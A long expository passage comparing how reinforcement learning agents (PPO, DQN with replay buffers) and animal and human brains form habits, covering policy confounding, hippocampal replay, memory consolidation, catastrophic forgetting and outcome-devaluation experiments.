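Their formal definition concerns the part of the situation that the agent actually uses, written Φ(s). A policy π confounds Φ if, for some situation and action,

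Rπ(Φ(s), a) ≠ Rπ(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for what happens next instead of for the reward. The left side is the reward in the situations that the policy visits. On the right, do(Φ(s)) means that someone sets Φ(s) from outside, so that every situation sharing it counts, whether or not the policy ever goes there. For example, an agent that follows the routine always earns 1 on arriving at the green goal. If an experimenter put it there, it might earn 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

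A perfect correlation doesn't by itself make an agent forget the signal. In the three-arrow agent, two arrows that always agreed would receive identical gradients, so any lead that A had over C would remain. But a deep network uses the same weights in many parts of the maze, and they keep changing while it trains on the routine. If those changes weaken the signal's influence, the agent makes no mistake that would cause training to restore it.

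To see whether this happened, Suau and colleagues swapped the colour in the agent's memory at different stages of training and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Near the end of the upper path, the swap had a strong effect after 10,000 steps, a weaker effect after 30,000 and none after 100,000. At the starting point, the effect kept growing, so the agent still used the colour to choose a path but then followed that path without using the colour.

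A routine can also make an irrelevant cue sufficient for choosing actions. If an agent always starts in the same place and takes the same ten steps, the time determines its position, so it can choose every action using only a clock. Suau and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents playing video games relied on a timer or on clouds in the background.

### Tests with small and large buffers

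Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in three small grid worlds, with ten random seeds each, and tested the agents in versions of those worlds that disrupted the routine.

| Environment | What the routine makes unnecessary | How the test disrupts the routine | Did random actions help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Remembering the signal | Ice moves the agent to the other path | Yes |
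| Key2Door | Remembering whether it has the key | The agent starts near the door without the key | No |
| Diversion | Noticing which row it is in | A sign forces it into the lower row | Yes |

In all three, PPO first improved in both the original and the altered version. As it settled on a route, its score in the altered version fell while its score in the original stayed high. DQN kept doing well in both versions long after it had found the best route.

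PPO and DQN differ in much more than replay. DQN learns values while PPO adjusts probabilities directly, and they also explore and process batches differently. A better test of replay compares DQN runs with different buffer sizes. DQN coped with the ice when its buffer held 100,000 experiences, but its score in the icy maze declined when the buffer held 10,000. The other two environments gave similar results.

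The timing fits the explanation. In the T-Maze, DQN's share of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, the small buffer had deleted every experience from that period, but the large buffer would keep some until step 120,000. The settings suggest training lasted about 100,000 steps. If so, the large buffer never deleted anything, and the experiment doesn't show what would have happened after it deleted those early experiences.

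Continued exploration could replace the missing variety. When 10% of DQN's actions remained random throughout training, it could still handle the ice with the small buffer. If exploration in the original runs fell linearly, random actions also made up about 10% of the large buffer once it was full, so the large buffer and continued exploration may have supplied similar amounts of variety. When Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of PPO's chosen actions with random ones, its score in the icy maze no longer fell.

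The researchers built these very simple environments to expose the problem, and the results don't show how common it is in realistic ones. The ice also doesn't make either goal less attractive, so the tests can't distinguish habits in the strict sense, which persist when the outcome is no longer wanted, from goals that the agents pursued by following the wrong cue.

### How the advantage can protect a neglected cue

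PPO's failure puzzled Suau, because PPO normally learns from advantages, which should have made it more robust. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proves that subtracting a value estimate shrinks the updates from common combinations of situation and action:

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of this combination among all those that look the same to the agent, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. The value estimate is an average that includes the combination itself, so the more common the combination is, the closer the estimate is to the combination's value.

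In Suau's version of Key2Door, the agent starts near the left end of a corridor, collects a key there and then walks right to a door. It can see whether it has the key. Suppose it uses only its location and has reached location 6, next to the door. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. The table shows how the advantages change as the policy improves.

| Chance of choosing the best action | Has the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
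|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, moving right with the key makes up 41.6% of the cases at location 6, and the other cases have an average value of about 0.477. The advantage is therefore 0.584 × (1 − 0.477), or 0.305. An agent that learned from the raw values would receive an update of size 1 every time it moved right with the key, however well it had already learned to do so, and no update when it made the same move without the key. This is committal behaviour again, and here it affects which cues the agent uses as well as which action it prefers.

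A baseline doesn't change the average update, so its benefit comes from batches that leave out some of the agent's possible experiences. When the agent chooses the best action 70% of the time, even a batch with 32 visits to location 6 has a 56% chance of including only visits with the key. In such a batch, raw values push the agent strongly to the right on every visit, while advantages hardly push it at all.

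The last row may also explain why random actions didn't help in Key2Door. Random actions protect a cue only if they lead to situations where the cue matters. With two possible moves, replacing 20% of the agent's choices at random produces a wrong move about 10% of the time, but the agent still reaches the door without the key in only about one visit in a thousand, or fewer.

Suau tested the idea in the same three environments, again with ten seeds, using PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. Agents that learned from raw values did badly when the test disrupted their routine, and those that learned from advantages did well. Larger batches helped the raw-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze. There, the agents had settled on a fixed path for each colour, so a larger batch repeated the same routes and still lacked the missing combinations.

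The T-Maze agents that learned from advantages kept using several routes. This may also explain their success, because an agent that varies its route collects data in which location doesn't reveal the signal. The experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from the size of individual updates and how much from the more varied data that followed.

Suau suspected that advantage normalisation, a routine step in most versions of PPO, had cancelled the protection in the earlier experiments. Before each update, this step subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the spread. Suppose a batch contains only visits to location 6 with the key, and the agent moves right on 90% of them. Normalising multiplies the advantage of moving right by about 55, from 0.006 to about 0.33. In the altered version of Key2Door, PPO did badly with normalisation and much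 better without it.

In Key2Door, leaving out one line of arithmetic helped PPO keep using the key without any replay, which weakens the case that on-policy learning itself caused PPO's failures. The comparison between DQN's small and large buffers doesn't have this weakness. Suau's theorem applies only if the agent bases its estimates at least partly on actual later rewards, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to use the right cues in more complicated environments.

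### Correlations that random sampling leaves in place

Random sampling changes the order in which an agent uses its records, but not their contents. Like averaging, it can remove most of the credit for a coincidence such as the woman's song, but not for the smell of fresh bread. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that standard agents exploit any feature that correlates with reward and fail when the correlation breaks.

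A correlation that comes from the agent's own routine lies between these cases. Suppose a tenth of the episodes in a T-Maze buffer come from early wandering, when location matched the signal half the time, and the rest come from the routine, when it always matched. Location then matches the signal in 95% of the records, the same rate at which arrow C matched arrow A. The agent can learn to use the signal from the other 5%. Once it has deleted the early episodes, location matches the signal in every record, and neither random nor prioritised sampling can separate the two cues.

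As long as the exceptions remain in the buffer, Q-learning can learn more from them than the policy gradient could in the arrow example, where an agent with a firm habit learned very little from its mistakes. The size of a Q-learning update depends on how wrong the value estimate is, not on how likely the policy is to choose the action. An agent that expects a reward of 1 and replays an old episode that gave −1 has an error of −2, however firm its routine is.

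Lin warned that old experiences can become irrelevant or harmful if the environment changes, as they would if the left-hand bakery closed. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) adds that even in a stable environment, data from an old policy can create misleading associations between actions and outcomes, because they may not reflect the situations that the current policy will lead to. Lin's filter, which skips actions that the agent would now rarely choose, reduces such problems but would also remove many of the exceptions that keep the signal useful.

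Suau and colleagues suggest that agents could choose more carefully which experiences to delete, instead of always removing the oldest. For example, an agent might keep a small random sample from every stage of its training. In the T-Maze, that would preserve some of the early wandering. It wouldn't help an agent that had followed a single route from the start. That agent would have to leave the route at least occasionally to learn what relying on its location had kept it from noticing.

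## What the brain replays and which memories it makes lasting

A rat's brain also replays old experiences. When a rat stops to eat, rests or sleeps, place cells that fired in sequence along its path often fire again in the same order or in reverse, many times faster than before. This hippocampal replay doesn't sample experiences at random. Some paths come back far more often than others, and a few are paths the rat has never run. Researchers disagree about what determines the selection, which matters here because replay seems to affect which memories last.

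### Ripples and the order of replay

Most replay occurs during *sharp-wave ripples*, bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus that last about a tenth of a second. To interpret a burst, researchers first record where each place cell fires while the rat runs, then calculate which path best explains the cells that fire during the burst. The results depend on how strict the criteria are. In *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020) recorded 2,586 bursts from five rats. Most bursts each pointed to a particular stretch of the maze, but only 13% ran through their stretch clearly enough to count as forward sequences, and 15% as reverse ones.

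In a familiar place, forward replay is more common before a run, and reverse replay is more common after it, when the rat has reached the reward. Reverse replay resembles Lin's method of replaying a walk backwards from the reward. *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, a review, describes an experiment in which the number of reverse replays increased with the size of the reward but the number of forward replays did not. In *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, reverse replay at one end of a familiar track rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 events a minute when the reward there became larger than the one at the other end.

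Several groups have tested whether replay is merely a by-product of learning by interrupting ripples, usually with a short electrical pulse as each one begins, and the animals' spatial memory got worse. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (Roscow, Howe and colleagues, 2025) cites this work alongside experiments that strengthened replay. In those experiments, researchers paired a sound or smell with an object's location and presented the cue again during sleep, and later recall of the location improved. In another experiment, on a task that rats already knew well, large rewards improved their memory on the harder trials, and interrupting ripples reduced that benefit.

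This is good evidence that ripples matter for memory, but weaker evidence about their content, because the pulse usually interrupts every ripple, whichever path it represents. Animals without ripples also tend to learn more slowly rather than fail to learn. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, find support for replay having a role in both maintaining memories and making decisions.

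### Paths the animal hasn't taken

DQN's buffer holds only steps that some version of the agent took, but replay in the hippocampus can include paths that are new to the animal. Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, list experiments in which rats replayed shortcuts they had never taken and routes through a rewarded area they had seen but never explored. After one foraging task, the replayed paths resembled random wandering, although the rats' own movements had not.

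Igata and colleagues tracked the replay of an efficient route while rats learned it. The rats ran from a start to a checkpoint with a little chocolate milk, then to a goal with ten times as much. After 11 to 14 trials, the researchers moved the checkpoint's milk to a second checkpoint. At first the rats still ran to the old checkpoint, found nothing, and visited the new one only after reaching the goal. They needed 26 trials on average to settle on the efficient route, from the start through the new checkpoint to the goal. In the last third of that period, the bursts already represented the stretch from the start to the new checkpoint more often than any other. They began to represent it more often about 16 trials before the rats settled on the route, though this lag varied enormously.

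The paper's abstract states that the rats had never exploited the route, but its results report a small number of passes along that stretch. The rats may therefore have needed a little experience of it before they replayed it. Even so, replay was ahead of behaviour, which uniform sampling from a buffer of past steps could not produce.

Imagined paths could help a learner that has settled into a routine. If the woman knows one street from her weekday walks and another from her Saturday walks, she might connect them in her head and prefer the new route before trying it. But replay can combine only what the learner already knows. If an agent in the T-Maze had never reached the purple goal after a green signal, it could imagine arriving there, but it would have to guess the reward. The woman had to guess in the same way about the turn that her neighbour's diary left out.

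### Reward or surprise

Many researchers have assumed that replay favours reward. *Remembering rewarding futures* collects evidence that replay in CA1, part of the hippocampus, tends to lead towards rewarded places, including some the animal has seen but not visited. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* reports that replay during sleep is biased towards larger rewards.

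However, a newly discovered reward is also a surprise. Igata's rats replayed the paths to the new checkpoint more than the path from there to the goal, even though the goal held ten times as much milk. If replay depended only on the amount of reward, the rats should have replayed the path to the goal more.

Roscow and colleagues built a task to separate reward from surprise. Six rats ran in a maze whose three arms gave sugar water on 75%, 50% and 25% of visits. A rat got nothing for entering the same arm twice in a row. The rats had 22 daily sessions of about 45 trials each. From session 16, the best and worst arms gave sugar water on 87.5% and 12.5% of visits, and for the last two sessions these two arms swapped probabilities. Once a rat has learned the odds, getting sugar water in the worst arm is much more surprising than getting it in the best arm.

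The researchers did not record replay in these rats. They fitted a Q-learning model to each rat's choices, with a separate value estimate for each combination of the last arm visited and the next arm chosen. They then let the model replay 1 to 100 stored trials between sessions and tested whether this improved its predictions.

| What the model replayed | Predictions compared with no replay |
|---|---|
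| Combinations chosen at random | No better overall |
| Combinations in proportion to their reward | No better overall |
| Always the combination with the largest recent errors | Significantly better, even with one replayed trial |
| Combinations in proportion to their recent errors | Better on average, but not significantly |

With 100 replayed trials, the third rule gave the best predictions for four rats and the fourth rule for the other two. None of the rules helped when the researchers shuffled the order of the trials, so the improvement came from matching the course of learning, not just the overall odds.

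Suppose a rat has learned the original odds, and ignore the value of later visits. It expects a reward of 0.75 in the best arm, so three visits in four give an error of 0.25 and the fourth gives an error of −0.75. The average size of these errors is 0.375, and the worst arm has the same average. In the middle arm every error has a size of 0.5. A learner that always replayed the arm with the largest average error would keep returning to the middle arm, although it could never predict that arm any better. After the swap, the average error in the two changed arms rises to 0.625, so the same rule selects what the rat has to relearn.

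Roscow and colleagues also recorded 617 neurons in the hippocampus and 1,406 in the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating reward, from three other rats doing the same task. They looked for pairs of neurons whose joint activity in the maze reappeared during ripples in the rest period afterwards. Pairs with one neuron in each region had been most active as the rat approached an arm where it expected sugar, so they reflected expectation rather than error. Pairs within the striatum had been more active after sugar in the middle arm than after sugar in the best arm, as a surprise signal would be.

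The study gives reasonable evidence against replay that depends on reward alone, but weaker evidence that replay depends on prediction error. The researchers tested only six rats and didn't correct the main test for multiple comparisons. Any process that changed the rats' expectations between sessions might also have improved the model. The direct recordings support replay of prediction errors only within the striatum.

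*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* proposes the same kind of priority for people. Good and bad surprises count alike, because either means the learner's estimates need correcting.

### Usefulness for future choices

A learner could avoid replaying the middle arm forever by asking whether replay would change what it does. *Exploring replay* explains a theory of this kind by Mattar and Daw, from 2018, in which the priority of a memory is

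usefulness = gain × need

*Gain* is the extra reward the animal would earn at a place if replaying the memory changed its choice there. *Need* is how many times the animal expects to be at that place, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose the woman expects a bun worth 6 on the left and one worth 5 on the right, and always chooses the better one.

| What replay would teach her | Prediction error | Gain |
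|---|---|---|
| The left is worth 8 | +2 | 0, because she goes left anyway |
| The left is worth 4 | −2 | 1, because she switches to 5 on the right |
| The right is worth 8 | +3 | 2, because she switches from 6 on the left |
| The right is worth 3 | −2 | 0, because she wasn't going there |

Three of these errors are the same size, but only one changes her choice. If she expects to pass the corner 20 times in the coming weeks, learning that the right is worth 8 has a usefulness of 40. A memory that would gain her 6 points in a town she will almost certainly never visit again has a need of 0.1 and a usefulness of 0.6.

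The theory also explains the order of replay. After an unexpected reward, the gain is largest for the step that led to it, then for the step before that, so replay runs backwards. Before a run, need is greatest for the places just ahead, so replay runs forwards. The theory also explains why an animal replays a place where it got a shock, since staying away changes its choices.

The trouble is that the brain would have to know what a replay would achieve before performing it. Diekmann and Cheng point out that it would need to try out an update for every stored experience, note the effect on behaviour, and then undo the change. Synapses probably can't do this. Their own model uses information that is easier to come by. After one experience has come back, the priority of each other experience e is

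R(e) = C(e) × D(e) × (1 − I(e))

where C is the strength of the memory, which grows with repetition and reward, D is its closeness to the experience that has just come back, taking account of walls, and I is a temporary inhibition that stops the same place from returning immediately. In simulated mazes, agents with this kind of replay learned much faster than agents with random replay and almost as fast as agents that calculated usefulness. They did so only in a mode that mostly produced reverse sequences. Another mode produced more realistic shortcuts and forward sequences but was barely better than random replay.

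Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, model replay without any value estimates. In their model, the brain links each experience to its context, a fading mixture of whatever came just before. At rest, one memory brings back its context, which brings back a neighbouring memory, and so on. The bakery door shares most of its context with the street before it and the bun after it, so the three tend to return together. New and rewarding experiences come back more often because they form links faster.

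With a single set of parameters, this model reproduces the general pattern, but not the exact numbers, of many of the findings that researchers had taken as evidence of reinforcement learning. If the model is right, replay might be biased towards reward only because the animal formed stronger memories around the reward, and not because the brain is updating value estimates.

Models that strengthen whatever they replay have a problem similar to committal behaviour. The strongest memory is replayed most often, each replay strengthens it further, and other memories are replayed less often. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by making an item less likely to start a replay the more often the learner has encountered it. They expect that the brain also limits this feedback in some way, but their model doesn't specify the mechanism.

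### Replay of weak and neglected memories

Several experiments suggest that the brake exists. In *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023) let four rats run on two new tracks, with 16 laps on one and between 1 and 8 on the other. In the first half hour of sleep afterwards, the rats replayed the 16-lap track about 1.9 times a minute and the other track about 1.1 times. They then ran on both tracks again for about 15 minutes each. In the sleep that followed, they replayed the less familiar track more often, about 2.2 times a minute compared with about 1.6 for the more familiar one.

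More laps on a new track therefore led to more replay, but greater familiarity reduced it. A buffer that sampled every lap equally would have favoured the 16-lap track by more than four to one after the first session, whereas the rats favoured it by less than two to one. The buffer would still have favoured that track after the second session.

The number of awake replays on each track predicted which track the rats would replay more in sleep. Sleep may therefore continue a selection that began during the experience, when the brain still had information about novelty and reward.

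People's brains seem to replay weak memories more than strong ones. In *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information*, Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) taught 24 people the names and parts of 15 imaginary satellites, then scanned their brains while they rested. Activity patterns for the satellites that a person had remembered worst reappeared most often. When tested again 12 hours later, people better remembered the satellites whose patterns had reappeared more during rest. The average correlations were small, about −0.15 and 0.11, and brain scans are too slow to show the rapid sequences that electrodes detect in rats.

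Zhou and colleagues also draw on experiments in which replay was biased away from an animal's recent path. In one, rats deprived of food on some days and water on others chose freely between an arm with food and an arm with water. Thirsty rats mostly ran to the water, but their replay shifted towards the food arm. When the rats were hungry, their replay shifted towards the water arm. The shift was present before the first run of the day, so that day's choices can't have caused it.

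This is hard to reconcile with replay that rehearses the animal's favourite option, and it doesn't look much like sampling from recent experience either. Planning for the next day might explain why a rat replayed the other arm after a session, but not why it also did so before the session. Perhaps replay protects memories that the animal is not currently using.

Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found signs that replay in people serves both planning and the protection of memories. Before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After seeing the result, when they had no choice to make, they replayed paths they had visited less often recently. Some of the rival accounts may therefore be compatible, because they describe replay at different moments.

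If replay does protect neglected memories, it could partly offset the effect of committing early to one option. A woman who always goes to the left-hand bakery would still remember what the right-hand one was like, much as a learning agent can keep training on old experiences if its replay buffer retains them. But she wouldn't find out if the right-hand bakery had since hired a better baker.

### Catastrophic forgetting and mixed practice

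Memories need protection because new learning can overwrite old learning. Suppose the woman spends some months in a town where the bakery with a red door is good, then some months in another where the bakery with a red door is bad. The good bakery scores +1 and the bad one −1. She estimates a bakery's value by adding a weight for red doors to a weight for the town she is in, and all weights start at zero.

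In the first town, the error changes both active weights equally, so the red door and the town each end up at 0.5. When she moves, her estimate for the second bakery starts at 0.5, and the error of −1.5 again changes both active weights equally. The red door falls to −0.25 and the second town to −0.75, which gives the correct total of −1. But her estimate for the first bakery has also dropped, from 1 to 0.25, although she hasn't had a bad bun there.

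This is *catastrophic forgetting*, and it happens because both towns use the weight for red doors. It can be far worse in a large network where many tasks share most of the weights. If she alternated between the towns and changed the weights a little each time, the weights would approach 0 for the red door, +1 for the first town and −1 for the second. Those weights were always possible, but learning one town at a time led to different ones. Mixing experiences this way is called *interleaving*, and a replay buffer does it automatically as long as it keeps the old entries.

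The theory of *complementary learning systems* holds that the brain learns at two speeds. The hippocampus stores single experiences quickly, and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly from many of them. Replay gives the neocortex new experiences mixed with old ones. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* presents this division as a response to a general trade-off in neural networks between learning new and arbitrary associations quickly and preserving what the network already knows.

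However, mixed practice isn't always best for people. In 2018, Timo Flesch and colleagues had people learn by trial and error to sort pictures of trees under two rules, one about the leaves and one about the branches. People who practised one rule for a long period before starting the other did better on a final mixed test than people who switched between the rules throughout. Standard deep networks, by contrast, forgot the first rule when they practised one rule at a time, and mixed practice prevented this. The networks forgot less if they learned how the trees varied before learning either rule.

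The same order of experience can therefore help one learner and harm another. Practising the two rules separately seems to have helped people keep them apart. In the bakery example, a woman who treated the two towns as separate from the start would have no shared weight to overwrite. Experiments on the order in which a network learns its tasks are a poor guide to how the same order would affect a person's habits, unless the network and the person divide up their experience in similar ways.

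### Which changes reach long-term memory

If the neocortex learned from everything that the hippocampus stored, it would also learn the coincidences. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2024), in *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, propose a filter. In their model, every experience proposes a pattern of changes, strengthening some synapses and weakening others. The short-term system always accepts the changes. The long-term system accepts them only if the short-term system already contains a similar pattern. The test is

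r = Σᵢ wᵢ wᵢ*, with long-term learning only if r ≥ θ

where wᵢ is the current strength of synapse i in the short-term system, wᵢ* is the proposed change, and θ is a threshold.

The table shows five good buns, each with one cue that stood out. To keep the numbers simple, r is scaled so that a perfect match gives 1, and different cues have an overlap of 0. The example also assumes that short-term memory moves halfway to each new pattern and that the threshold is 0.2.

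| Morning | What stood out before the bun | Overlap r | Does long-term memory change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smell of bread | 0 | No |
| 2 | A song | 0 | No |
| 3 | Smell of bread | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4 | A red umbrella | 0 | No |
| 5 | Smell of bread | 0.31 | Yes |

The first morning leaves the pattern for the smell at half strength, and the second halves it again to 0.25, which is enough to open the gate on the third morning. The song and the umbrella never recur, so they change only short-term memory and soon fade. If two unrelated mornings had come between the first two smells of bread, the overlap would have been only 0.125 and the gate would have stayed shut. The filter therefore misses some reliable experiences, particularly widely spaced ones, but a miss does little harm because the experience will probably recur.

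Even an imperfect gate can help a lot. Suppose a quarter of all experiences repeat a reliable pattern and the rest are one-off events. If the gate lets through 60% of the reliable experiences and 1% of the others, 95% of the experiences that reach long-term memory are reliable. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar found in simulations that this filtering made long-term recall much clearer than in a system without a gate. They also cite experiments on fruit flies in which repeated pairings of a smell and an outcome entered long-term memory but single pairings did not.

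The gate has much the same effect as averaging over a large batch, but it doesn't require waiting for the batch to fill. It also has the same weakness, because the smell of bread passes the gate whether or not it has anything to do with the quality of the buns.

In the reinforcement learning version, the overlap becomes the reward multiplied by the learner's confidence in the action it chose. Rewarded actions therefore enter long-term memory mostly when the learner took them confidently. This would favour early habits, since a woman who always turns left is confident about turning left. If she tries the right-hand bakery once and enjoys it, only her short-term preference changes, and she has to go back while that preference lasts for it to become long-term. The rule doesn't easily explain why people can avoid a food for years after it has made them ill once, so the brain must have at least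 one other way to form long-term memories.

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, ask how much the neocortex should learn from a memory, even a reliable one. Their model has a "notebook" that stores 100 examples exactly and a "student" that learns from repeated replay of them. The examples come from a "teacher" whose answers can contain random noise. Without noise, more replay always made the student better at predicting new examples. With moderate noise, replay improved the student's predictions at first but later made them worse, because the student began to learn the noise. With very noisy examples, almost any replay made its predictions worse.

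A version with a single weight shows why. Suppose the woman visits an unfamiliar bakery once, and the bun is 5 points better than she expected. If real differences between bakeries have a variance S and day-to-day luck has a variance N, the best lasting change is a fraction

f = S/(S + N)

of the surprise. When S is four times N, f is 0.8 and she should raise her estimate by 4 points. When S is a twentieth of N, f is about 0.05 and she should raise it by about a quarter of a point. If she replayed the visit until her estimate matched it perfectly, she would make the full change of 5 in either case.

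Sun and colleagues propose that the brain stops consolidating when further replay would make new predictions worse, and that the hippocampus keeps the details. To judge when to stop, the brain could hold back a few memories to test the neocortex's predictions, or use the speed of early learning as a sign of how predictable the subject is. The paper doesn't establish that the brain uses either strategy.

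This proposal conflicts with replay that always favours the largest prediction errors. The middle arm in Roscow's maze gives the largest errors because its outcome is random, and the neocortex ought not to learn randomness. Both ideas could be right if replaying surprises and consolidating memories serve different purposes. For example, replay might update the rat's current estimates in the striatum without storing each surprise in long-term memory.

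### Whether replay makes the brain a batched learner

Replay lets the brain learn from experiences after they happen, reuse them, and mix some old ones with new ones. In these respects, an animal that sleeps is more like DQN than like a streaming agent. But it still learns while awake, sometimes from a single lap of a track.

The brain also reuses experience less evenly than DQN's first buffer, which used each stored step about 32 times, whatever the step contained. In the first half hour of sleep, rats that had run on the two tracks replayed the longer experience about 56 times, or 3 to 4 times per lap, and the shorter one about 33 times, or roughly 9 times per lap. These counts include only the replays that the electrodes could detect.

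The comparison with batches is weakest for averaging. No experiment here shows that the brain holds its synapses fixed all night, adds up the changes and applies them in the morning. A ripple usually represents one path, and if synapses change during it, the next ripple starts from a slightly different brain. Successive places within a replay are also neighbours, whereas DQN draws its steps at random to avoid learning from neighbouring steps together. The neocortex may still average over many experiences, but as an online learner does, through many small updates.

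A closer machine equivalent would be an online learner with a small, selective memory that gradually trains a second, slower network. This learner could be less prone to premature habits than a plain online learner if its memory favoured neglected options, or more prone if only confident and rewarded actions reached the slower network. Which effect is stronger in animals is unknown, and describing the brain as online or batched won't settle it.

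### Remembering a reward and wanting it

Most of this evidence concerns what animals and people remember. Braun, Wimmer and Shohamy (2018), in *Retroactive and graded prioritization of memory by reward*, had people search small on-screen mazes for a gold coin worth a dollar. Half the mazes contained a coin, and people couldn't tell which until the end. At every step they saw a picture of an unrelated object.

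A day later, people remembered objects better the closer those objects had been to a coin. This pattern didn't appear for mazes without a coin or in people tested after 15 minutes, so it seems to have developed during consolidation. It was stronger when people had rested a few seconds longer after a maze, and it recurred in two further groups. Braun and colleagues suspect that replay was responsible, but they did not measure it.

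In this experiment, credit from the reward spread backwards to people's memories of the objects they had seen before it, much as an eligibility trace would spread it, and the effect lasted at least a day. But the experiment did not test whether people came to like an umbrella because it appeared one step before a dollar, or whether they would have made an effort to find another.

Rats can remember a reward without being motivated to seek it. The thirsty rats that replayed the food arm kept a memory of the food active on days when they mostly chose water. That memory would help a rat when it next became hungry, but it isn't itself a preference for food. Similarly, the rats that rushed to the salt sprayer must have remembered where it was the whole time they were avoiding it.

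Roscow's results with rats come closer to showing that replay affects motivation, because the model with replay predicted which arm the rats would choose. But a rat might choose the best arm because it remembers that sugar is likely there and wants sugar, or because it has formed a habit of going that way. Replay could strengthen either the memory or the habit. To tell which, an experiment that interrupted ripples after training would have to test the rats twice, once when they wanted the sugar and once when they had drunk all they could.

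## When reinforcement produces a habit and when it produces a goal

The standard way to tell a habit from a goal is *outcome devaluation*. In one form of it, researchers test rats once when they want sugar and once when they are full. The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the method for rats that had learned to press a lever for food.

### The outcome-devaluation test

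A rat first learns that pressing a lever produces food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer produces anything. If the rat was pressing to get pellets, it should press less than a rat that still wants them, but if it was pressing out of habit, it should press about as much as that rat.

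The lever produces nothing in the last stage because a rat that got a pellet it now found disgusting could learn from it to stop pressing. Without pellets, the rat will press less only if it remembers what the lever used to produce and no longer wants it. Experimenters also have to rule out that the animal presses less just because it is full. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank either the flavour they had worked for or a different one before the test. Mice with little training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one.

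Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on how long the rats have trained. After moderate training, rats pressed less once the food had lost its value. After extensive training (*overtraining*), they kept pressing. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually transfers control from a system that depends on outcomes to one that links a situation directly to a response. If so, the same reward produces a goal first and a habit later.

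Other experiments with rats show a less regular pattern. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after 2 or 8, and they stopped responding to it again after extended training. The early insensitivity can't come from overtraining, so a rat that keeps pressing the lever after devaluation may not have learned yet what the lever does. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training.

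*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier work in which two features of the training seem to matter. Rats that can choose between two responses while they learn stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Rats trained on interval schedules become less sensitive to it than rats trained on ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it, so pressing faster gains very little. These schedules control when reward is available, not when the learner updates, but they are good evidence that the amount of reward doesn't determine which disposition forms.

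### Five failures to produce habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported an overtraining effect in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. After one day of training, people pressed less for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. After three days, they kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits by overtraining, twice with close copies of this experiment.

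| What people worked for | Number of people | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Coins in a game | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

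In the first experiment, people pressed a foot pedal to prevent a shock to one wrist or the other. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to that wrist's warning fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and longer training made no significant difference. The other experiments had similar results. One comparison in the noise experiment suggested that longer training had an effect, but people who had trained for twice as long didn't show it.

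These results don't show that people have no habits. Most of the training lasted three days or less, and some of it an hour or less, while de Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. People may also have formed habits during the experiments but overridden them, since they had plenty of time to remember that they no longer wanted the snack.

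Two later groups also failed to reproduce the 2009 result, one at several sites and the other in a brain scanner, as in the original study. Both found that most people didn't adjust their pressing much after devaluation, however long they had trained. They suggested that a single day of training had already produced habits, so more training could add nothing.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that many of those people still wanted the food. They could take it home, and nobody would make them eat it when they were full. The researchers replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 then changed their behaviour strongly. This included 77% of those with three days of training and 56% of those with one, so more training made students, if anything, more sensitive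 to devaluation. In this experiment and in the data from the two earlier groups, people who still liked the devalued reward tended to keep pressing for it. The correlations were only about 0.2 to 0.3, so weak devaluation probably explains some of the persistent pressing but not all.

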